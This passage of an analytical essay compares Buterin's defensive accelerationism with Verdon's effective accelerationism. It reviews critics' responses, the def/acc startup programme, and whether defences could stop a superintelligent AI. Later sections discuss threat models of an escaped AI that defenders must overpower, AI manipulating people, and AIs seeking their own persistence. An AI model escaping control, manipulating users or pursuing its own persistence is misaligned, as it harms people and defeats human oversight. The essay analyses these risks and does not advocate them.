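Verdon argues both that people can't steer technology and that they shouldn't try. In the interview he says that "anything that can happen will happen": some people will stay biological, some will change their genes, some will merge with machines, and some minds will be wholly artificial. He says nobody can stop this. Hsu gave the example of a world where one region slows AI down and the other lets it run, and Verdon agreed that the slow region would become irrelevant, a view he sums up as "accelerate or die".

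His account of his own career, however, suggests that people can steer technology. He started the Beff Jezos account as an anonymous outlet for his ideas while he worked at Google. He later used it to change what people in technology believed, because he thinks beliefs direct talent and money and so determine which technologies exist. He left a secure job in quantum computing to pursue a different kind of chip, which he says might otherwise have taken another twenty years to appear. He wants to turn research towards forms of intelligence less modelled on humans. He says the world is "way more steerable than you think". Buterin could use all of these examples to support his own case. If one physicist with an anonymous account can shift the direction of a technology, governments and philanthropists with billions to spend can presumably do it too, as Buterin thinks they did with solar power.

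Verdon and Buterin mainly disagree about who should steer technology and how. Verdon is comfortable with founders, investors and persuasion. Buterin accepts these but also wants public money and deliberate collective choice, because he thinks profit will leave important things unbuilt. Verdon's complaints about AI companies lend Buterin's view some support. Verdon says that a company guided by market demand would never try to build a single dominant AI. But later in the same interview he says the heads of the AI laboratories took up the idea of human-level AI because they saw that it would be among the most useful products in the world and would bring in a lot of revenue. If he is right about their motives, market demand is pushing companies towards the outcome he fears.

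Verdon's argument that people shouldn't steer is stronger. He thinks worried people want to reduce *variance*, the range of things that might happen, and that doing so would end discovery. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose theorem relates how fast a population adapts to how much its members vary. His argument builds on the e/acc founders' case for markets, and he adds that a central authority, however clever, can take in only so much information. This is persuasive to people who have watched a large organisation pick winners, and also to Buterin, who expresses distrust of central control in much of his essay.

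Hsu objected that people worried about AI would welcome as much variance as possible, provided that the chance of things going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon answered that nobody can have that combination, because extreme bad events and breakthroughs belong to the same distribution.

This answer works fairly well against a ban on advanced AI, which would remove the good extremes along with the bad, but it works poorly against d/acc. A vaccine ready within a month of an outbreak and software that resists hackers both remove bad extremes without preventing breakthroughs. Fisher's theorem doesn't help either. Natural selection can continue through many failures because other members of the population survive, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to adapt. Verdon likes to compare accelerationists to investors, whose wealth compounds because they accept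 risk. Sensible investors also avoid bets that could take everything they have, because they would have nothing left to compound.

### Does competition spread power better than design?

Verdon shares much of Buterin's fear of concentrated power. He told Manifold that the greatest danger in AI is a large gap in capability, because a company or country far ahead of another could model the other's behaviour well enough to control it. He also thinks that concentrated power attracts the worst people, however decent the person who first holds it. Unlike a system with a single centre, a system with many can carry on after somebody captures one. Buterin's objection to the OpenAI board was similar.

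Verdon and Buterin disagree about the remedy. Verdon thinks competition will close the gaps if governments don't interfere and developers publish their work, but Buterin thinks somebody has to maintain the balance, as the Ethereum community had to when most of its network came to depend on one program.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin gave a reason to doubt that competition would stop one AI developer from pulling ahead, which depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If capability grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor every year, so the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. If growth is faster than exponential, the advantage widens. For example, suppose capability is 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Five years before T, the leader is 1.25 times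 as capable as the other developer. Two years before T the ratio is 2, and 1.1 years before T it is 11. No real technology reaches infinity, but an AI that speeds up its own development could follow such a curve for a while, and the runner-up would fall further behind even while working just as hard.

Verdon doubts that growth will look like this. He says that people who expected AI to improve itself explosively overnight misunderstood optimisation theory and the physical limits on computing. There are only so many reactors to power the chips, and he expects progress on present hardware to flatten into an S-curve for some time. On an S-curve the leader slows first and the others catch up, which is when his confidence in competition makes most sense. Yet he also says AI "can improve itself further", and counts this among the main reasons not to stop it. Both could be true if self-improvement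 is real but slow. But his case for spreading power through competition depends on improvement staying slow, while his case that delay would forfeit enormous benefits is more persuasive the faster improvement is.

*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* also reports a complaint against Buterin's side, that decentralised systems give up speed in exchange for distribution. A vote among the holders of a cryptocurrency can take weeks to reach a quorum, while AI changes by the month. The article adds that the companies such a vote was meant to restrain could buy enough of the currency to win it. These are serious problems for governing AI on a blockchain, but they hardly affect the rest of d/acc, since air filters and secure software protect people without a vote.

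### Open source and hardware

Buterin and Verdon seem to have agreed most on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on a person's own machine. By a16z crypto's timings, they spent about eighteen minutes of their debate on these topics and eight on whether AI should slow down. Verdon told Manifold that e/acc supports open source as an imperfect way of spreading power. He wants everyone eventually to own a personal AI and the computer it runs on, because he thinks the owners of a central AI could secretly change what it tells people to serve their own interests. Buterin wanted the open-source movement to lead the work on connecting brains to computers for much the same reason.

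Verdon also proposes extending the US First Amendment's protection of speech to what AIs produce. He would create an equivalent of the Second Amendment's right to bear arms for computing power, so that people with their own hardware could resist a government that had plenty of it. He wants to narrow the gap in computing power between individuals and the government, though he does not think everyone needs a supercomputer at home.

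Verdon and Buterin are both enthusiastic about open source, but they differ on defence. As with guns, arming everyone equally keeps the peace only where defending is reasonably easy. Where one attacker can do far more damage than a defender can prevent, it makes disaster more likely, which is why Buterin insists on defence as well as decentralisation. Verdon grants that AI can cause chaos, and he calls attack and defence a game of cat and mouse. His remedy, like d/acc's, is better AI to strengthen computer systems and protect people's health. But he assumes that defenders will build it as a matter of course once they have capable AI, while Buterin thinks that people have to build it on purpose, preferably early.

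The concentration of hardware is a problem for both d/acc and e/acc. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* observes that only a few companies can make or afford the chips that train the most advanced models, and treats this as the strongest e/acc criticism of Buterin. Blockchains don't change who owns the chips. But competition hasn't changed it much either, and the article notes that the internet spread power for a time before a few platforms concentrated it again. If scarce chips undermine decentralisation by design, they undermine decentralisation by competition at least as much. Verdon hopes that new kinds of chip will make AI cheap enough to spread. He founded a company that designs them, so he has a financial interest in that view, though he also gave up a secure career for it.

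### What would a delay cost or buy?

Verdon told Manifold that AI's potential benefits are so large that nobody can estimate how much people would lose by stopping it. He listed longer and healthier lives, new sources of energy and settlements on Mars. When an interviewer asked whether he would want China to stop too if the United States paused, he replied that both countries would break any deal by continuing in secret. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, he also argued in the dispute with Buterin that slowing down to build safeguards would let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

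Hsu argued that to control AI, a government would have to control everyone who might build it. That would require a world government, and whoever ran it would control humanity. Verdon added that this government would have to watch every computer and every person in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge.

The objection that hidden work would defeat a ban is strong against a permanent ban, and Buterin raises something similar against plans to hand AI to a single international body. It is much weaker against a temporary delay, because hidden work might only erode a short pause, and a few large chip factories are easier to monitor than work done in basements. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Verdon describes people who want to slow down as retreating into a corner, where they will be safe for a while and then die. Under d/acc, people would use the time to build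 defences, and a year that produced better vaccines and more secure networks would have helped even if AI arrived as powerful as before.

Verdon also rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which he says can only destroy, whereas intelligence creates order. This is a fair point about AI's benefits, but it doesn't answer Buterin's reported argument in the debate, which was about monopoly. The sole owner of a very useful and powerful technology may be as hard to resist as the sole owner of a nuclear bomb, and Verdon's own warnings about capability gaps imply this.

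Verdon's position on government has softened a little. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is right. He argues that people at the top should make only a few simple choices, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate, because so little information reaches them. He could imagine regulating AI this way, but he disliked every proposal at the time and preferred no regulation until people understand the technology better. The temporary limit on large-scale computing that Buterin had floated in 2025 would be a similarly simple choice, though Verdon would presumably oppose any such limit.

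### Artificial life and a ledger

After the opening arguments, the longest part of the debate, at eighteen and a half minutes, was about autonomous agents and artificial life. In the Manifold interview, Verdon says that morality should not depend on what a mind is made of. He wants people to ask how to align human culture with the survival of machines, as well as the reverse, and hopes for a symbiosis in which neither is a parasite on the other. He expects to benefit personally, and said he would "absolutely" upload his mind.

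Buterin also foresees uploaded minds, but he wants people to merge with machines so that humans stay in charge. Verdon sees merging as one of several possible futures and says he is at peace with all of them.

The debaters then spent about fourteen minutes on cryptocurrency as a "trust layer" between humans and AIs, a natural topic for both. Verdon thinks of capitalism as a ledger that makes self-interested parties useful to one another, and he sees no reason why some of those parties shouldn't be machines. Buterin has promoted cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders check how an AI reached a decision without seeing its inner workings. But a ledger helps only while each side has something the other wants. If machines could eventually do everything better and more cheaply, trade alone would not guarantee humans a place in the economy.

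### What they took and what they left

Accelerationists accepted the parts of d/acc that they already believed. Cowen and Andreessen could endorse its optimism, and Verdon shares its attachment to decentralisation and distrust of state control. Verdon also fears a permanent tyranny run by AI, and Buterin's essay makes almost the same political argument.

Accelerationists mostly did not address extinction risk. Andreessen's view of AI changed little. In August 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discussed why AI is best understood as code and how today's worries resemble old arguments about nuclear technology. Buterin's whole case for treating AI as an exception is that it is a new kind of mind.

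Verdon does address the risk, but he explains it away. He told Manifold that people tend to bring about what they think about, an effect he calls *hyperstition*, so fearing an AI catastrophe makes one more likely. This has some merit. He argues that talk of all-powerful AI helped persuade the heads of AI companies to build it, and that research into dangerous viruses can end in a leak. Taken strictly, though, the argument would also rule out preparing for pandemics, since nobody can design a vaccine without thinking about disease. Verdon doesn't apply it that strictly himself. In his comparison of a fast-moving Earth with a stagnant one, an asteroid destroys the stagnant Earth after its people have convinced themselves that asteroids aren't a problem.

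Verdon's other reassurance is that present AIs have little interest in their own survival, since they start up, do some work from notes and shut down. He allows that this might change, and his own theory suggests that it should, because he holds that things last by pursuing their own persistence and gathering energy. This closely resembles the instrumental convergence argument that Buterin uses to explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous. Verdon also believes that a mind far ahead of others can predict and control them, but he applies this to rival companies and governments and seldom to the relationship between AIs and people.

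Verdon rejected outright the idea that anyone should choose technology's direction collectively or slow anything down. He conceded a little on direction when he urged people to stop fixating on AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks and to work on medicine and efficiency instead. This is effectively differential development, but he would leave individuals to decide whether to take the advice.

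Some of the distance between the two men may be performance. Verdon told Manifold that he designed the Beff Jezos character to be extreme because social media rewards opposing extremes, and he wanted to create one against the safety movement. He said he had always expected a synthesis to follow and thought the time for it had come. He talked at length about open source, decentralisation and making AI strengthen people's defences, but did not mention Buterin or d/acc in the interview.

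## Why did people worried about AI risk, and effective altruists, welcome the essay?

Buterin published his essay during a bad fortnight for the people most worried about AI. OpenAI had just agreed to take Altman back, and some people on Twitter were treating effective altruism as a villain. Mowshowitz, who has never been an effective altruist, described the period as brutal for anyone covering the same subjects as him. He called Buterin's essay the bright spot and reported that the reaction to it "seems universally positive".

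Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI since 2009, posted the essay's table of contents there with some quotations. He wrote that a lot of it resonated with him, but that he had conflicting feelings about trying to create social movements and ideologies like this one. He didn't explain his unease, but it is understandable, since traders were selling coins called d/acc within a day of the essay appearing.

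*AISN #27*, a December 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, opened with d/acc, ahead of its account of the OpenAI affair. The center is a nonprofit that had organised a public statement earlier that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter summarised Buterin's case that AI may be an exception to technology's good record. It also covered his discomfort with government control, mentioning Stalin and Mao, and his four fields of defence. It ended by calling his a thoughtful view of the technologies most likely to keep civilisation safe.

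The editors' summary made d/acc look more complete than it is. They presented its four fields as society's protection against the risks of AI, in place of strong government control. They left out that Buterin treated superintelligence as a separate problem, and that his answer to it was for humans to merge with AI. Their readers could easily have concluded that he hoped to prevent extinction with vaccines and secure software.

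Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Buterin in 2024 and credited him with winning praise from two camps that were at odds. Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever retweeted with approval. The latter is a Twitter account that warns, mostly in jokes, that AI could kill everyone.

### What they liked

Mowshowitz thought worried readers responded warmly partly because Buterin said plainly that AI might kill everyone. They had reason to think he meant it, since in 2023 he had put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 10 per cent. The following year he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered this to 8 or 9 per cent, mainly because AI had advanced more slowly than many people expected. Wiblin's own estimate was about the same or slightly higher.

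The essay also helped them answer the accusation that they hated technology. Wiblin complained to Buterin that the hosts of another podcast had described effective altruists as simply against technology. He thought nearly everyone in the dispute eventually wants almost every useful technology, and that they disagree about which ones have to come first. Buterin recalled that in 2020, when the New York Times was about to reveal the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander, the people who later split into effective altruists and e/acc were on the same team. Mowshowitz fits Wiblin's description. He endorsed all of Buterin's points about the benefits of technology, the harm of delay and the value of defence, and said he was essentially fully on board wherever AI was not involved.

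People worried about AI risk and effective altruists agreed easily because the idea was familiar. Bostrom had been recommending differential technological development for two decades, and effective altruists were already working on pandemics. The Center for AI Safety praised the four fields, but many of its readers already supported that work. The essay also flattered this audience a little, since a famous outsider had reached conclusions close to theirs. Because they already agreed, their praise is weak evidence that Buterin changed anyone's mind.

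Effective altruists and people worried about AI risk had lacked an appealing message for programmers, and d/acc supplied one. Mowshowitz thought it was a great message for an individual or a company, who could keep working by developing helpful tools that don't push AI towards general intelligence. He doubted it could guide a whole industry, because he saw no way for everyone to choose the safer path while competition pushed the other way.

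Buterin said these readers welcomed the essay because he had taken the fear that AI might create a totalitarian world government as seriously as the fear of extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian police let a protest take place, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. Wiblin similarly suspected that people who seem to be arguing about whether AI will go rogue are often arguing about whether to trust authority. He traced his own trust to growing up in Australia, where the government was sometimes stupid but seldom malevolent, and Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".

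Wiblin found this hopeful, because the two camps might share both fears and differ only in which they put first. He ranked rogue AI first, with AI-enabled tyranny not far behind. This helps explain why each side could read the essay without feeling attacked. But the order matters a great deal once somebody proposes a policy. If a government monitored every large computer, it might make rogue AI less likely and tyranny more likely, so people who agree on both dangers would still disagree about the policy.

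### Buterin, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Under Habryka's post, one reader wondered whether there was an opposite of a "scissor statement", a claim that splits any group that hears it, because Buterin seemed to have written one. The reader said that Bostrom had covered similar ground in a 2013 paper, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had probably done so at length around fifteen years earlier, but that neither had calmed the quarrel with e/acc. The reader blamed the pull of social media, accusing Yudkowsky of chasing put-downs on Twitter and Bostrom of courting controversy to get podcast audiences. The reader also thought it relevant that Buterin was 29, while Yudkowsky was 44 and Bostrom 50.

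Another reader gave a simpler explanation. Buterin was a billionaire with five million Twitter followers who had appeared on the cover of Time, and accelerationists respected him far more than they did the other two. He therefore had more to gain from describing a future that included the accelerationists' hopes, most of which he shared. The first reader thanked the second for the correction.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. A third reader said the podcast was probably one in which Bostrom worried that opposition to AI might grow too strong. That was a concession to the accelerationists, but it won him no comparable truce. Bostrom had the ideas and, at least on that occasion, the conciliatory tone, but unlike Buterin he hadn't co-founded Ethereum.

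### What Nielsen found missing

The most careful response came from Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute and writes about the risks of technology. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) worked through the essay passage by passage two days after it appeared. Nielsen liked the essay chiefly because it was not a "totalizing vision". He thought visions that explain everything by one principle tend to work horribly in practice, and he counted both Marxism-Leninism and e/acc's faith in techno-capital among them. Buterin, by contrast, wanted to use markets without worshipping them, and to take safety and fairness seriously without making either the only goal.

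But Nielsen kept pointing out that Buterin distrusts profit as a guide without saying how markets should change. Safety is often a *public good*, something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and companies supply too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen gave the example of Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He mentioned the carbon price as one model for correcting a market, and in a footnote he raised the idea of a tax on harms done by AI.

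This objection is serious because it weakens the feature of d/acc that readers worried about AI risk liked most. Choosing profitable products more carefully works for a company selling secure software to banks, but it does little for a vaccine factory that stands idle until the next pandemic, because someone would have to fund the factory in the meantime. Buterin funded his own biological projects with a cryptocurrency windfall, which tends to support Nielsen's objection.

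Nielsen also doubted that open source would keep people in control of machines they had merged with. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser in principle, he wrote, but hardly anyone has the skill or time, so in practice he uses what the toolmakers give him. A superintelligent assistant might rewrite the browser on request, but he thought that saying exactly what you want is also a skill, as any film director knows.

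Nielsen added his largest reservation a day later. Humanity has usually found ways to govern dangerous technologies, and has responded more strongly to worse threats. Nielsen read d/acc as an attempt to strengthen this feedback, and approved. But there may be what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. No government could control those, and the only protection would be for nobody to learn the recipe. D/acc seemed very sensible to him if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thought it was a good start that needed "some creative extension" before he would embrace it.

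### How universal was the praise?

Mowshowitz reached his verdict within the week, from a small sample. He named Cowen and Andreessen on the accelerationist side and only Nielsen among those worried about AI. That same week, Nielsen declined to embrace d/acc as it stood.

The worried readers he didn't name also had reservations. On LessWrong, one asked how people could unite behind a ten-thousand-word collection of one man's beliefs, and challenged others to summarise d/acc in a paragraph without looking at anyone else's summary. Another pointed out that the d/acc label left out people who think some technologies must slow down or stop. A third, who said the essay was "speaking my language", feared that AI might by its nature work against defence, decentralisation and democracy. This reader also expected AI to speed up science and technology more than philosophy, which offers few checkable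 answers to train on, so that people might acquire new powers faster than the wisdom to use them.

People worried about AI risk and effective altruists welcomed Buterin's description of the problem and his programme for everything except superintelligence. Hardly any of them accepted his answer to superintelligence, which was to merge with AI. Mowshowitz called merging a confused concept, Wiblin suspected it was a vain hope, and Nielsen said he was more pessimistic than Buterin, though he admitted he hadn't yet taken the idea seriously enough. A LessWrong reader objected that anyone serious about preserving human values should start with human lives as they are now, not by installing connectors in everyone's brain.

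The count didn't include critics who reject both camps. The linguist Emily Bender spent that week dismissing talk of human-level AI and of existential risk as hype, whether it came from Altman or from the directors who had fired him. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for effective altruism, transhumanism and several related beliefs, which they see as overlapping ideas common around the Californian technology industry. Buterin's essay, which looks forward to uploaded minds and settlements on other planets, would fit their description well. Nielsen, who was friendlier to these movements, made a similar point when he listed effective altruism, e/acc, d/acc and progress studies as versions of "technocratic capitalism". On that view, the praise was less surprising than it looked, because it came from groups with similar ideas that had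 recently fallen out.

### The def/acc programme

Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the London company Entrepreneur First, made the best-known attempt to act on the essay six months later. He had advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) recommended Buterin's essay and one by Nielsen, and announced a programme for founders of defensive companies. He wrote that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it, which he called blunting the spear, or by strengthening the shield. Better shields seemed to him "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation.

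The programme had Entrepreneur First's usual terms. Founders received a stipend to cover twelve weeks of living costs while they looked for partners and ideas, and in return Entrepreneur First got an option to invest. If it used the option, it paid $125,000 for 8 per cent of the new business, valuing it at about $1.6 million, and added another $125,000 that would turn into shares at a later funding round. Twelve more weeks of help with raising money followed. Clifford ran the programme himself, starting in London in September 2024, and also took a few teams that already had companies. His advisers included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits. Entrepreneur First also extended its deadline for people who had heard Buterin's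 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Clifford adopted Buterin's focus on defence and much of his optimism, but little of his distrust of power. In his announcement, he asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with better cyber weapons, and his first example of a shield is missile defence, which Buterin had ranked below sturdy infrastructure. He later defined def/acc as building the infrastructure for "the future where our values win", although Buterin had criticised the assumption that one's own side will always be both good and dominant.

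It is hard to tell what the programme achieved. *hacking away at p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the cohort created companies building defensive technologies, but Entrepreneur First seems never to have published a list of them. On his website in late 2026, Clifford names some of the firm's successes but links none to def/acc. He mentions only the 2024 programme, although Microsoft had invited people to register for future cohorts. Two years is a short time for a startup, so the lack of a famous company proves little, but outsiders can't check whether any of these businesses has made anyone safer.

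The label spread further among people working on AI risk than the companies did. Several groups held hackathons, short events where participants build prototypes. Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* drew 26 people, and Halcyon Futures, which supports leaders working on AI security, sponsored a *def/acc hackathon* in New York with a track on biosecurity. The organisers of BlueDot and EF's *AI Security Hackathon* told safety researchers that they cared too much about direction and too little about magnitude, which startups could supply. Buterin had been making the opposite criticism of accelerationists, that they cared too little about direction.

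In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange (2025) called defensive acceleration perhaps the most important strategy against extreme risks from AI, and credited Clifford with arguably doing more for it in Britain than anyone else. But he wrote that nobody seemed to have gone beyond "catchy slogans" to spell out what it required. Scientists, he said, would release a tool with a paper promising faster vaccines, and never check whether vaccine developers wanted it or could get it to work. Many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. He proposed giving defenders early access to new AI models and running randomised trials to measure whether tools made them more effective. He later told Wiblin in an interview that defensive acceleration was a more robust response to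 AI-assisted biological attacks than access controls or safeguards on the models, and the least explored.

Moulange expected businesses to do better than universities at this, because customers pay only for tools that work. But he also described a tuberculosis vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing and then essentially shelved in favour of a shingles vaccine using the same technology. Nielsen's question about markets was still open in April 2026, when Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc "Has a Funding Problem". Writing for Gitcoin, whose grants Buterin had used as an example in the essay, they argued that d/acc needed a map of existing defensive projects, a way to vet which of them reduce harm, and money to fund those that do.

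## Can defensive technology protect people from superintelligent AI?

Readers worried about AI mainly doubted that any of Buterin's proposed defences would help against a machine far smarter than the people who installed them, even if every air filter, vaccine factory and secure program on his list were funded. Buterin had partly conceded this in 2023, when he treated superintelligence separately from his four kinds of defence and proposed merging with AI instead. He made stronger claims for defence in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, and stronger ones still in July 2025, when he argued that good defences might stop a hostile superintelligence from killing everyone.

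### Only one try

One reader commenting on Habryka's LessWrong post criticised Buterin's use of smog, acid rain and ozone damage as examples of harms that people later repaired. The reader argued that all three had existed for years before anyone fixed them. People have to survive one version of a technology to build the next, the reader said, and they might get only one try with a superintelligence.

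Details in Buterin's essay make the objection look stronger. He notes in *My techno-optimism* that London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than during the smog of 1952, and that people then accepted it as normal. Chinese cities cleaned up much faster. He cites estimates that smog there took more than five years off people's lives in 2014, and says that by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in Western cities when he visited. Even that cleanup took about six years, during which everyone could see the problem.

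The objection is unfair to the essay, though. The reader took Buterin's main argument to be that human defence has always exceeded expectations. But right after the environmental cases, Buterin treated AI as an exception, partly because a superintelligence might leave no survivors, so he had already made the one-try objection himself.

If AI is an exception, none of Buterin's success stories shows that people can build defences in advance against an attacker nobody has faced. His best answer is that some defences work without anyone knowing what the attack will be. A HEPA filter, which traps tiny particles as air passes through it, catches natural and engineered viruses alike. Many of the physical defences on his list are general in this way, which is a better argument for them than the history of smog. But a superintelligence could choose an attack that doesn't come through the air, which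 a filter wouldn't stop.

Another LessWrong reader answered the objection by questioning how much stronger a superintelligence would be. The reader argued that an AI's usefulness might grow only logarithmically with the combined gains in its computing power and algorithms, so that each tenfold increase would add the same fixed amount. If so, people using the previous, more reliable version of an AI could defeat a newer one that had escaped, provided they held most of the world's computers and weapons. The reader expected armed forces to meet that condition.

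A rough calculation shows how much the outcome depends on *f*. If an AI's strength in a conflict is its ability multiplied by the resources it commands, and the older AI has an ability of 1, the defenders can win only if their advantage in resources is larger than the escaped AI's advantage in ability.

| How ability grows with *s* | Advantage in resources the defenders need when *s* = 1,000 | When *s* = 1,000,000 |
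|---|---|---|
| Logarithm: 1 + log₁₀(*s*) | 4 times | 7 times |
| Square root of *s* | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| In proportion to *s* | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, defenders with a hundred times the resources would win easily, even against an AI with a millionfold gain. If it grows with the square root, they would beat the weaker of the two escaped AIs and lose to the stronger. The square root also has diminishing returns, so the reader's argument works only if returns diminish about as sharply as they do with a logarithm.

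The reader said that current algorithms do show diminishing returns, but allowed that a better algorithm might not. How sharply returns diminish also depends on what one measures. Suppose a chess program gains 60 rating points each time its computing power doubles. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or 600 points. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 600 points ahead should score about 32 times as much as its opponent. That ratio grows with the square root of computing power, while the rating grows only with the logarithm. Test scores that flatten out are therefore weak evidence that an AI's power over the world will flatten out too.

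The calculation also assumes that the AI has escaped and that people still control nearly everything else. If the AI's owners trusted it, it would already be working inside the companies and armies that were supposed to fight it.

### When people are the target

Wei Dai, a LessWrong reader and computer scientist well known in cryptography, said Buterin's essay was "speaking my language." Wiblin later called Dai's comment one of the smarter sceptical replies. In it, Dai linked to his own earlier posts, including one about manipulation.

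Dai thinks manipulating people is much easier to automate than protecting them. An AI trying to get someone to buy a product or vote a certain way can test many messages and learn from which ones work. An AI that protects people has to judge whether someone changed their mind for good reasons, which no simple measurement can show. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar difficulty when Wiblin asked what he should put to Buterin. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising or rhetoric, and addictive products can harm people without making false claims. Community Notes, Buterin's favourite example of info defence, mostly corrects false or misleading posts, so it would miss much of this.

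Wiblin put a broader version of this objection to Buterin. When one machine finds a flaw in another, the owner can patch it, but nobody can patch human beings. Buterin answered that people should interact with the world through machines that protect them, and gave cryptocurrency wallets as an example. Early wallets signed whatever the user told them to. MetaMask now blocks known scam sites, and Rabby, which Buterin was using, simulates a payment beforehand and warns people who are about to send money to an unfamiliar address. He wanted AI to do this for everything people see online. Since most applications profit from exploiting their users, he thought the protection should come from businesses that depend on keeping users satisfied over the long term, much as a defence lawyer works for the client.

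This answer works well for fraud, because people who lose their savings know it and will drop a wallet that let it happen. It works poorly when manipulation succeeds, because the victims may be satisfied. A business that depends on long-term satisfaction would have little reason to intervene, and might learn to produce satisfaction by manipulating them itself. Dai's asymmetry therefore still holds in cases where people disagree about who is at fault, which Buterin had identified as the hardest to defend.

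Dai's fear that AI would speed up science more than wisdom is even harder to answer with defensive technology. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai thought that finding a way of thinking about values that convinces everyone might take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works. He added that people use morality partly to compete for status, which few will admit. Nothing on Buterin's list would supply such a breakthrough. His polling tools find out what people agree on, which may be false. This matters for Buterin's own proposals, because someone considering uploading their mind needs to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be them. An AI can't settle those questions by experiment, as it might settle a question in chemistry.

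### One dangerous field

In the interview, Wiblin summarised another of Dai's arguments, that an AI that is a better scientist than any human will open many new lines of technology at once. An advantage for attackers in even one of them might be enough to destroy civilisation, so people would have to be lucky in every field. For example, if AI opened ten fields, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of favouring defence, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35 per cent.

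Buterin replied that strong defence in other fields can make up for one where attack is easy. Cannons made castles useless, but he wasn't sure that war as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition. He thought the most advanced technology possible might be fairly favourable to defenders, but that people could still get into terrible trouble before reaching it, because a sudden advance upsets assumptions about what force can achieve and tempts somebody to use it.

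His reply works when an attack has to pass through several fields. An AI that had designed a terrible weapon might still have to break into a factory's computers to build it, and secure software would stop it whatever the weapon was. Buterin made this point when he said that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every doom scenario in which the AI hacks things. The reply fails when an attack needs only one field. Secure software will not slow an airborne plague once somebody has released it. Dai is right that the fields to worry about are those that are enough for an attack on their own, but there are probably fewer of these than fields in which attackers have some advantage.

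Attack and defence can also both improve suddenly. Buterin told Wiblin that sewage monitoring for Covid would probably still detect a modified version of the virus, but that a wholly new pathogen would be much harder to find, and weapons made with nanotechnology harder still. Defence could improve suddenly if clean air became universal or people uploaded their minds.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a March 2025 LessWrong post, raised the possibility that some threats have no defence and questioned whether small communities could make their own protection. A village can use solar panels, but only a large industrial group can manufacture them from raw materials. Buterin had hoped that one day every village might print its own vaccines. If the printers and their supplies come from a few distant factories, the village's safety still depends on whoever runs those factories.

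### Working with AI, or as part of it

Even a perfect defense against AI weapons would not ensure that people stayed in charge. When Buterin restated d/acc in January 2025, he named two dangers of building superintelligent AI the wrong way: "doom" and "irreversible human disempowerment". He had proposed merging with AI mainly to prevent disempowerment, and his critics attacked that proposal more than any other.

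Mowshowitz called the essay an excellent statement of the problem but thought it offered no solution in the case that matters most. As he saw it, either nobody builds AI that can outthink people, one group builds it first, or many groups build it at about the same time. The ten-year delay that won Buterin's polls would only postpone that choice. Buterin distrusted control by one group and expected a balance among many to be unstable, and Mowshowitz was even more pessimistic about that balance. That left Buterin's hope of developing AI that works with people instead of replacing them, but Mowshowitz thought every competitive pressure favored replacement.

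Buterin's own example of a good tool illustrates the pressure to replace people. He told 80,000 Hours that when he wanted a specific picture, he often needed twenty rounds of work with an image generator, erasing parts and asking for new ones. If one studio employs an artist who works like this and another sells the machine's first attempt, the first studio does well as long as the artist's improvements are worth more than her wages. Once the machine's first attempt is as good as her twentieth, the studio that keeps her has higher costs but no better pictures, even if neither studio wanted to replace artists.

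Buterin had a partial reply. He thought AI companies were very far from maximising profit because many people in them want to save the world, and to be the ones who do it, so a better story about what to build could change what they build. He also hoped that a large brain-computer interface industry would have its own reasons to argue that AI should not be separate from humans. These forces might well change which products people build first, but they are much less likely to keep a slower, more expensive product on the market after a fully automatic one has caught up.

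Merging humans with AI would have to survive the same competition. Buterin told Wiblin that he could be totally wrong about how people would reach human superintelligence, and that he wanted them to explore perhaps ten routes at once.

Wiblin thought merging with AI would probably come too late, since dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and brain-computer interfaces would take longer. He also doubted that the combination of human and AI would last, because he expected a human brain to slow down an AI, just as a bird would slow down an aeroplane built around it. The pressures that made companies and countries adopt AI would then push them to drop the human part, unless somebody banned pure AI and enforced the ban.

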